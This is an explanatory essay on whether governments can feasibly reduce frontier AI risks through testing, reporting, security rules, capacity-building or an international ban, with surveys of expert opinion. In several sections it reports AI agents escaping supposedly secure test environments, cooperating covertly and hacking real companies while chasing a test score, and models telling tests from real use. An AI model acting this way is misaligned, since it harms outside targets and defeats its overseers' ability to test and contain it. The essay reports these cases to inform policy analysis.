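# Can governments reduce the risks of frontier AI now? Testing, security, oversight and the limits of each

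## Frontier AI risks and what "feasible" means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, explaining a chemistry paper and operating a web browser. Since about 2023, governments have debated how to reduce the severe harm that these models might cause through misuse or malfunction. Much of the debate is about feasibility, meaning whether officials have the knowledge, staff and legal powers to reduce this harm, or could get them soon enough.

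### The models and their makers

The set of frontier models changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. None of them would count as a frontier model at the end of 2026.

Developers train a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights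 for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's own computers.

The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a "developer" as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI model, which includes many small firms. In discussions of severe risk, the word usually means the few companies that train frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may test what the model can do (such as find a flaw in software), what it tends to do when working alone, or what a determined user can get out of it despite its safeguards. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another.

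Three American companies have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026): OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, including the Mythos and Fable lines; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, come next, and both had new models out by July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, 2026). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of recent models.

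### What governments want to prevent

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is deliberate harm done with AI, from fraud to biological weapons. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or act against their operators' intentions, and the gravest is loss of control. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools, come from wide adoption. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a systemic risk under the Act may well count as malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' classification. Proposals to govern frontier models mostly address severe malicious uses and malfunctions.

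The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself rather than only answering questions) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first, and it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. The issue became urgent for the US government in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government testing of such abilities.

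Evidence on biological and chemical weapons is harder to interpret. In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Making a weapon would still require someone to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers try to measure how much AI helps through uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Weapons law and treaties limit what researchers can ask participants to do, so they often substitute harmless tasks requiring similar skills. The early studies had few participants and found small effects or none, but a later one, on models without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice.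 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from November, reports a newer warning by an international group of experts that frontier AI is lowering the expertise needed for a biological attack.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. According to Bengio and colleagues, this requires a system that is capable of undermining control, has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Some experts think the scenario is implausible, while others consider human extinction a possible outcome. Based on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, and the Singapore Consensus repeated that judgement in August 2026.

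By then, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). One target of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Break-ins like these bear on the condition of opportunity, because an agent that can leave its test environment has opportunities its developer never meant to give it. They are not loss of control in the strict sense, which requires that nobody has a clear way to get control back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rated the overall evidence as weak. It attributed this to the immaturity of evaluation science and explicitly warned against reading it as a finding of low risk.

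The international classification has no separate category for model theft. Bengio and colleagues treat poor cybersecurity as a risk factor, something that makes other harms more likely. This seems right, because a thief who has the weights can run the model where no developer is watching for misuse. An intruder might also secretly tamper with a model so that it serves a hidden purpose, though nobody has established how practical that is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the existence of its Mythos model, the model's capabilities and the company's internal risk assessment in an unsecured data cache. The leak involved information about the model and not its weights, so it is weak evidence of how well the company protects the weights.

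### From a 2023 proposal to today's measures

The idea of regulating "frontier" models as a class took shape in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, applied the term to highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because they wanted precautions to begin before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and that models spread. They called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and for some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They did not think the models of 2023 had yet reached the threshold in their definition,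 which they acknowledged was too imprecise for a statute. The definition common today leaves out danger and covers only the most capable models at a given time, so a model that was dangerous when it led the field stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it can still do everything it could before.

Most of the measures now under discussion come from that list. Governments can require developers to publish a safety framework (a plan for identifying severe risks and the safeguards each requires), report serious incidents, and leave employees free to warn the authorities. They can test models, or have an outside body test them, before or after release. They can set security requirements for model weights and for the systems used to train models. They can acquire the power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. All of these measures depend on institutions with enough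 money and enough staff who can judge test results.

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that a presidential order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. NIST's official page now calls the body the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its published work appeared under the name CAISI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks". NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and don't include loss of control.

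Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that oversees whether developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act.

### Five tests of feasibility

A measure is feasible now if a government could carry it out within about two years. That depends on several conditions, and meeting one does not necessarily bring a government closer to meeting the others.

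A measure is technically feasible if someone knows how to do what it requires. Suppose a parliament votes by a large majority to ban the sale of any model until its developer has proved that the model will never help anyone make a pathogen. Even if the law is valid and popular, no developer can comply, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

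Suppose the parliament instead chooses a less demanding measure and tells a government laboratory to run an established set of hacking tests on every new frontier model within two weeks. The tests exist and work reasonably well. But the laboratory has nine staff, four models arrive in the same month, and the engineers it would like to hire earn several times a civil servant's salary at the companies they would be testing. The measure passes the technical test but fails the institutional one, which requires a body that has, or could have within two years, the people, money, computers and access to do the work.

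A well-staffed laboratory may still lack legal authority. Its testers might find that a model gives detailed help with attacks on water systems, and the minister might order the company to keep it off the market. But if the law only lets the laboratory sign voluntary agreements and gives the minister no power over releases, a judge could lift the order within a week. The legal test is therefore whether a power exists, or could exist in time, and whether its use would survive in court. The Center for American Progress raised a similar objection in 2026, saying that the US administration had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress.

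Legislatures can grant powers if they want to. The political test is whether the people whose consent a measure needs could plausibly give it, and keep giving it for long enough. Suppose a government has a sound licensing bill and a regulator ready to run it, but its coalition partner threatens to leave if the bill comes to a vote. The bill passes the earlier tests but fails this one. A measure can also lose support after it takes effect. President Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and then did so.

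The remaining criterion is adequacy, which is a matter of degree and depends on the particular risk. For example, a government could require every frontier developer to publish a safety framework. This would be among the easiest regulations to implement, since twelve companies published or updated such documents in 2025, mostly without a legal duty, and a small office could collect them. Publishing a framework would not slow a foreign intelligence service trying to copy a leading model's weights. But the requirement might work fairly well against a developer tempted to skip its own safety tests, because outsiders could compare the company's conduct with its promises.

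### Three claims that people confuse

The claim that governments cannot regulate frontier AI might mean that they can't do anything useful now, that they can't do enough, or that they won't. People on both sides of the argument switch between these meanings.

Governments can do something useful about frontier AI risks if even one measure is technically, institutionally, legally and politically feasible and lowers some severe risk by a worthwhile amount. To show that they can do enough, one would have to add up the effects of all the feasible measures and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. Nobody can do this with much confidence for loss of control, where the evaluations themselves are immature. If government testers find a serious flaw and the developer fixes it before release, that is good evidence that governments can do something useful, but almost no evidence that they can do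 enough. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. This weakens the claim that governments can do enough, but fixing the flaw was still useful.

Predicting whether governments will act is different from judging whether they can. A measure can be politically feasible, in the sense that consent is within reach, and still not happen because no minister makes it a priority. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international assessment, was talking about political will when he told Transformer that the ball was in policymakers' hands (*Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, 2026). Such forecasts have a poor record even over short periods. For example, the US order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any intention of creating a mandatory licensing requirement for AI models, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take two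 of Anthropic's models out of public reach.

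## Whether to act before the evidence is complete

Even when a measure is feasible, officials may be unsure whether to adopt it yet. They may restrict something harmless if they regulate a technology while they know little about it, or write rules for a kind of product that soon disappears. But if they wait until they understand it, companies and customers will have come to depend on it, and the harm may already have happened. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, for technology in general. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock argue that AI is an unusually hard case because even a model's developers may not know at first what it can do.

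People give roughly four answers to the dilemma. Some want modest measures now, mostly under existing government powers. Others want governments to build up staff, information and legal authority but not restrict companies yet. Sceptics would keep intervention to a minimum, at least until the risks are clearer. Campaigners for a ban on the most advanced AI think all three approaches are far too weak.

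### Why the warning may come too late

Suppose a government needs three years to recruit specialists, set up secure testing and pass the laws it wants, but the first convincing evidence of a danger comes only one year before the danger itself. A government that waits for the evidence will be two years late. In general, if capacity takes a time *T* to build and the warning comes a shorter time *W* before the danger, the government has to start at least *T* − *W* before the warning. Winter and Bullock rest much of their case on this lead-time argument.

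The numbers in the example are invented, but there are reasons to think *T* is long. Winter and Bullock point out that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, establish secure testing and design lawful powers. Security may take even longer. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), even developing the option to protect some model weights against foreign states could take years, because developers have to guard the weights while many strangers use the models.

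*W* may be short because AI improves quickly. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months, it is only at a quarter of the danger level a year before reaching it, and many people will see no emergency. Winter and Bullock give two precedents for this mistake. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while it grew by roughly 25% a year. The pace of AI improvement may also be rising. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025.

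Governments lose warning time if companies keep incidents to themselves. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes of AI agents inside OpenAI to May 2026. The company did not disclose its agents' break-ins until July 21, about two months later, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

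The lead-time argument applies only to what is slow to build, such as a team of experienced testers. Governments can issue orders quickly when they have to. The US order on testing came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the export controls on Anthropic's models followed within days. The argument therefore gives no reason to ban a model today if a government with the right staff and powers could ban it next year at a week's notice.

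It also can't show that a danger is real. An official could use the same reasoning to prepare for any imaginary threat, so governments need an independent reason to take a threat seriously. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this reason can come from modelling, historical comparison and adversarial testing as well as from harm that has already occurred, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence.

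### Modest measures under existing powers

CSET's 2025 article *Beyond Corporate Promises* assumes that comprehensive legislation may be years away. Its proposals for the US government are meant to be cheap and have little downside.

The government would share what it already knows. Intelligence agencies could tell AI companies who is trying to break into their systems, and the national laboratories could continue using classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. In one existing partnership, the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The Department of Homeland Security would plan for emergencies that begin with AI and spread to other systems, such as the power supply.

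In return, the government and the public would learn more about the companies. CSET wants every frontier developer to publish the specification used in training, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Developers would also give enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and disclose who has access to model abilities such as hacking. Employees would have a secure way to contact a government body, and outside researchers would have legal protection when they test a model for faults.

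Finally, CAISI would bring companies and experts together to agree on best practices. This is appealing partly because the work itself reduces uncertainty. For instance, a working group might find that no developer can reach a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It would be much better to discover this before a legislature makes that level compulsory.

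CSET says that many of these measures need no new authority or resources. This is plausible for intelligence sharing and the meetings at CAISI. It is less plausible for transparency, because a company can decline a request, and CSET accepts that legislation may then be necessary. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation would probably also require a statute.

CSET notes that a company may feel pressure to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold if it expects a competitor to release a similar one anyway. Best-practice guidance from CAISI would help the company set a sensible threshold, but it wouldn't remove that pressure. The modest programme is therefore much more useful for companies that want to behave well but lack information than for those that know the risk and feel unable to stop.

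### Building capacity before regulating

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility, within ten years, of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
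2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such large military and civilian uses will inevitably require some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight will take years to build.

A preview draft by Winter and Bullock listed five assumptions. The final text drops the assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible governance. That was a good change, since a pessimist can accept the other four. But Winter and Bullock still say they favour the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, and someone who thinks AI is an exception will want more than preparation.

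The programme overlaps with CSET's but relies more on legislation and money. Developers would have to report to the government as well as publish information, and independent auditors would later check their reports. Reporting need not take much work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also have governments pay for better staff, protect employees who disclose a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, and set voluntary security standards for the whole supply chain. The strategy is "radical" because governments would spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that if AI may be as important as the Industrial Revolution, a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth paying for. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct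 Decisions* (2026), likewise favours policies that keep options open and work well whether AI develops quickly or slowly.

Libertarians object that a regulator given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulator, and that collecting information or hiring experts is hard to abuse. They worry more about the abuse of emergency powers, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need those powers in a real emergency. Given this conflict, they leave wider emergency authority out of their recommendations. This is prudent, but a government that followed their advice might foresee a disaster in detail and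 have too little power to stop it.

A more basic difficulty is deciding when preparation should give way to regulation. Bullock (2026) conceded in July that he can't promise everyone will agree on the moment. The events of 2026 show how hard agreement would be. After the break-ins by AI agents, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Ten days later President Trump said critics were raising things that wouldn't happen. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock mention rules that legislators pass in advance but that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators might find it easier to agree on the event before they know whose model will cause it.

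### Keeping intervention to a minimum

The case for waiting draws on a poor record of regulating new technologies. Winter and Bullock describe this case fairly, though they don't share its conclusion. Heavy regulation of nuclear power kept cheap clean energy off the market, and the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Writers such as Adam Thierer conclude that governments should enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI developers alone.

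Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more careful argument for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" means we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers never intended, with disastrous results. They argue that a state should not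 restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to invest in research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty.

They also expect restrictions on who may build or release powerful models to backfire. If only a few companies have permission, the market becomes more concentrated, and a single flaw can affect every product built on the same model. This supports the worry about regulatory capture. A large company can afford lawyers and testing staff that a start-up cannot, so it may welcome rules that keep rivals out. The worry is strongest for licensing and hardly applies to a reporting duty that covers about five of the largest developers.

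Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, examines measures such as bans on releasing a model. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. As a warning, they cite the US government's treatment of encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials undid the restrictions only later, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

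Their alternative is resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm and recover. That would mean paying people to find flaws and testing the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids against AI-assisted hacking. It would also mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials to guard against biological attack. These defences work no matter whose model the attacker uses, an advantage over controls on American developers when foreign and open-weight models are close behind.

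Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is different because new models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee. Defences prepared for known threats may not help against those abilities. Resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They add that voluntary testing before release, if governments do it well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided policymaking that resilience requires. This is a serious concession, because resilience needs competent government at least as much as testing does.

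The break-ins of summer 2026 challenge one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. They expected a badly behaved system to fail in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. They also thought that agents trained to maximise a score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. OpenAI's agents, however, hacked real companies while trying to raise their score on a test. Axios reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, which resembles the correction that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But they underestimated the harm an agent could do to outsiders while it was still being tested.

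They support some regulation. They describe transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government as "no regret" policies, worth having whatever AI turns out to be. Winter and Bullock support the same policies. The main dispute between them and more restrictive regulators is over powers to control who may develop or release a model.

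### Would regulation hand the race to China?

In American politics, the most influential argument for waiting is about competition with China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could erase a US lead of six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September, President Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and went further than Sacks by saying that winning the race would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

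This argument works only if regulation slows American developers appreciably but not Chinese ones, and if losing the lead would be worse than whatever the regulation prevents. Whether the first condition holds depends on the measure. If the lead is six months, a two-week test before release would use up about a thirteenth of it, or less if the company keeps developing its next model during the test. A year-long halt by American companies alone would use up all of it. Sacks's figure is therefore a strong objection to a long unilateral halt but a weak one to testing or reporting.

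The second condition is uncertain. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a ChinaTechNews news summary, relays the argument that Chinese progress depends closely on the pace of American progress. If so, slowing American development would slow China too. The summary is thin evidence, but the mechanism is credible, since CSET warns that China could steal American weights and quickly adapt the models. Some regulation therefore protects the American lead. A rule requiring developers to secure their weights properly would probably do more to keep China behind than a few extra weeks of development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, similarly treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national strategy.

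China does not reject regulation either. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even Xi Jinping. This does not show that Chinese rules slow Chinese frontier developers or that Beijing would keep an agreement, but Americans who assume that China would never accept limits should explain why.

### Halting development by agreement

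Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that testing and export controls "fall far short". Miotti (2026), *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, calls for a treaty banning AI that is vastly more capable than humans and able to act without them. He argues that the leading companies are trying to build such a system and that no technical method for controlling it is in sight. If he is right, even very careful testing of each new model would only let a government track the danger, not reduce it.

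He proposes that the United States ban the development of superintelligence at home and then form a coalition of countries that do the same. The coalition would deter outsiders with sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence. He thinks the ban could be enforced because the industry depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and analysts have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

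Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a related argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute. He values AISI but points out that it tests models only when companies volunteer them, and that it can't protect Britain from a superintelligent system built in another country. He proposes that Britain begin by banning superintelligent AI within its own borders.

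Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objected to a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely, asking how anyone could show that it is safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concludes that such a ban would lead governments to create one official institution to build it, giving the most powerful technology in the world to bodies that already have armies and police. This is a good objection to a ban that ends when someone proves superintelligence safe, but it is weaker against a permanent ban, or one that lasts until theoretical work or experiments on weaker systems have made the problem tractable.

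Enforcement is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the techniques for building capable models are widely known, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Miotti agrees about the trend, and expects that within a few years the necessary resources might be too small to monitor. He infers that governments must act before then, while Narayanan and Kapoor infer that restrictions would need to become ever more draconian. Both inferences are reasonable. A ban that worked for ten years and then failed would still be a success if people used the time to solve the control problem, but otherwise it would achieve little.

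Miotti compares his proposal to nuclear non-proliferation, noting that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. Several countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then without using them, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it, because on Miotti's account its makers could not control it.

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock saw no realistic chance that the United States or Europe would soon adopt a treaty against frontier AI development. The mood shifted over the summer, and in September Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination. But Trump told the same gathering that his administration rejected any globalist scheme to control AI. A treaty that includes the United States is therefore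 politically unrealistic for now. Miotti could still be right that a ban is necessary, and he admits that it will be difficult. If he is right about superintelligence, the measures that governments can carry out today are inadequate to the gravest risk. His supporters would still have reason to want those measures, since inspectors enforcing a ban would have to know how to recognize a forbidden training run.

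### A break-even calculation

The following illustration uses invented figures. A government spends 100 million dollars a year for five years on testing frontier models, or 500 million dollars in all. It fears an AI-assisted attack that would cost 100 billion dollars. Ignoring interest, the programme breaks even if

reduction in probability × 100 billion dollars = 500 million dollars,

which gives a reduction of 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. It would be enough, for example, to lower the chance of the attack from 3% to 2.5%. If the loss were a trillion dollars, a reduction of 0.05 points would do.

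This calculation makes early action look almost too easy to justify because the only cost it includes is the budget. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that testers wrongly judge a useful model dangerous, and that the resulting delay costs the economy 2 billion dollars. The expected cost of false alarms is then 500 million dollars, as much as the programme itself, so the break-even point doubles to 1 percentage point.

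Testing can also give people false reassurance. A hospital might put off replacing its old software because it has heard that the government checks AI models for hacking abilities. If this raises the chance of the attack by 0.2 points, the tests have to lower it by 1.2 points to break even. The harm from abuse of new powers is harder to quantify. An administration might use the threat of an unfavourable test result to punish a company that had criticised it, and much of the damage would be to the rule of law.

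Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation, because there is no suitable class of past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody could observe a fall in risk from 3% to 2.5%, and it may be unclear whether a policy lowers the risk at all.

The objection is sound against anyone who presents such a figure as a measurement. Still, the calculation helps to distinguish between two kinds of policy. A duty to report incidents can cause few harmful false alarms and gives officials little power to abuse, so its main drawback is its budget, and even a tiny benefit might justify it. For a power to block releases, the harms left out of the calculation could easily outweigh the budget, and the case for it depends on how accurate the tests are and who controls the testers. Winter and Bullock's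 willingness to spend almost without limit makes sense for policies like the reporting duty, where they can plausibly say that the harm to innovation is negligible.

### How urgent experts thought it was in 2026

Calls for urgency grew during the year, including from people who build the models. On July 9, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported on an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others, who want the arrival of superintelligence spread over many years, perhaps a decade. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that later that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. The statement did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination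 to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, because no company or country could easily do so alone, and that they disagreed about much else.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Their views deserve attention because they know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have commercial interests. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the industry's concerns as overblown or self-serving. Self-interest poorly explains the positions of the state legislators, or of the roughly eight in ten Americans who support more regulation of AI in polling cited by ChinaTechNews.

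Some informed commentators also dissented. Kapoor and Narayanan continued to argue in 2026 that governments should put resilience before restrictions, and Sacks thought overregulation was the greater danger. By late November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) was quoting a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Garekar had judged in September that significant AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

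## How researchers and policymakers rate the proposals

People who agree that governments should act soon may still disagree about which measures to choose. Governments have tried few of these measures for long, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count how many a policy prevents. Researchers therefore ask experts to judge the proposals in advance. In an ordinary survey, each expert scores a list of measures. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds, so they can clear up misunderstandings and change their minds. In a conditional forecast, they estimate how likely a particular disaster is with and without a measure in place.

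### The 2024 survey

One of the fullest comparisons of individual measures dates from late 2024, before the hacking agents and the new state laws of 2026. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks to take a survey, and 76 completed it.

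Respondents rated 27 measures that a developer could adopt, saying how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. They could also answer "I don't know", or "not feasible" if they thought the science was too immature to implement the measure robustly. Finally, they picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

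Eight measures did well on both the ratings and the combinations. For each measure, the table's range goes from the risk where the fewest experts thought it effective to the risk where the most did.

| Measure | Agreed that it would be effective | Considered it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits before release | 62–87% | 98% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
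| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 99% |
| Risk-focused company governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% | 99% |
| Risk thresholds, set by a third party, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | 98% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own tests | 63–83% | 97% |

Almost two-thirds of respondents included model audits in their ten.

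The feasibility figures are less reassuring than they look because they count everyone who did not choose "not feasible". No measure on the list scored below 91%. Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This is a reasonable way to isolate the value of an idea, but it leaves out the legal and institutional tests and most of the political one, so the 98% for audits is evidence only of technical feasibility.

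The sample may have leaned towards people who worry about AI. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, while four-fifths of respondents worked in universities or non-profits. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. The survey did not include loss of control among its four risks. It also did not ask about costs, so an expert who agreed that audits would reduce a risk might still have opposed requiring them.

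In an older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 51 experts rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. On average they agreed with all 50, and 98% endorsed third-party model audits. Such broad agreement in principle gives little help to an official who has money for three measures and must choose among them.

### Later surveys and forecasts

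More recent work supports the high rating for outside scrutiny. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had served in the US government, between April and July 2026. Testing and evaluation ranked first among ways to reduce catastrophic risk, with 74% rating its effectiveness four or five out of five, and international coordination ranked last. Most respondents' government experience makes their agreement with the 2024 panel more persuasive, though the Future of Life Institute supported this survey too.

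Respondents agreed less when the questions became more specific. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% wanted some regulatory standard, but they disagreed about which kind. Federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector were preferred by 36%, sector rules alone by 31%, and federal requirements across all sectors by 26%. Whichever option a legislator chose, most of those who wanted a standard would have preferred a different one.

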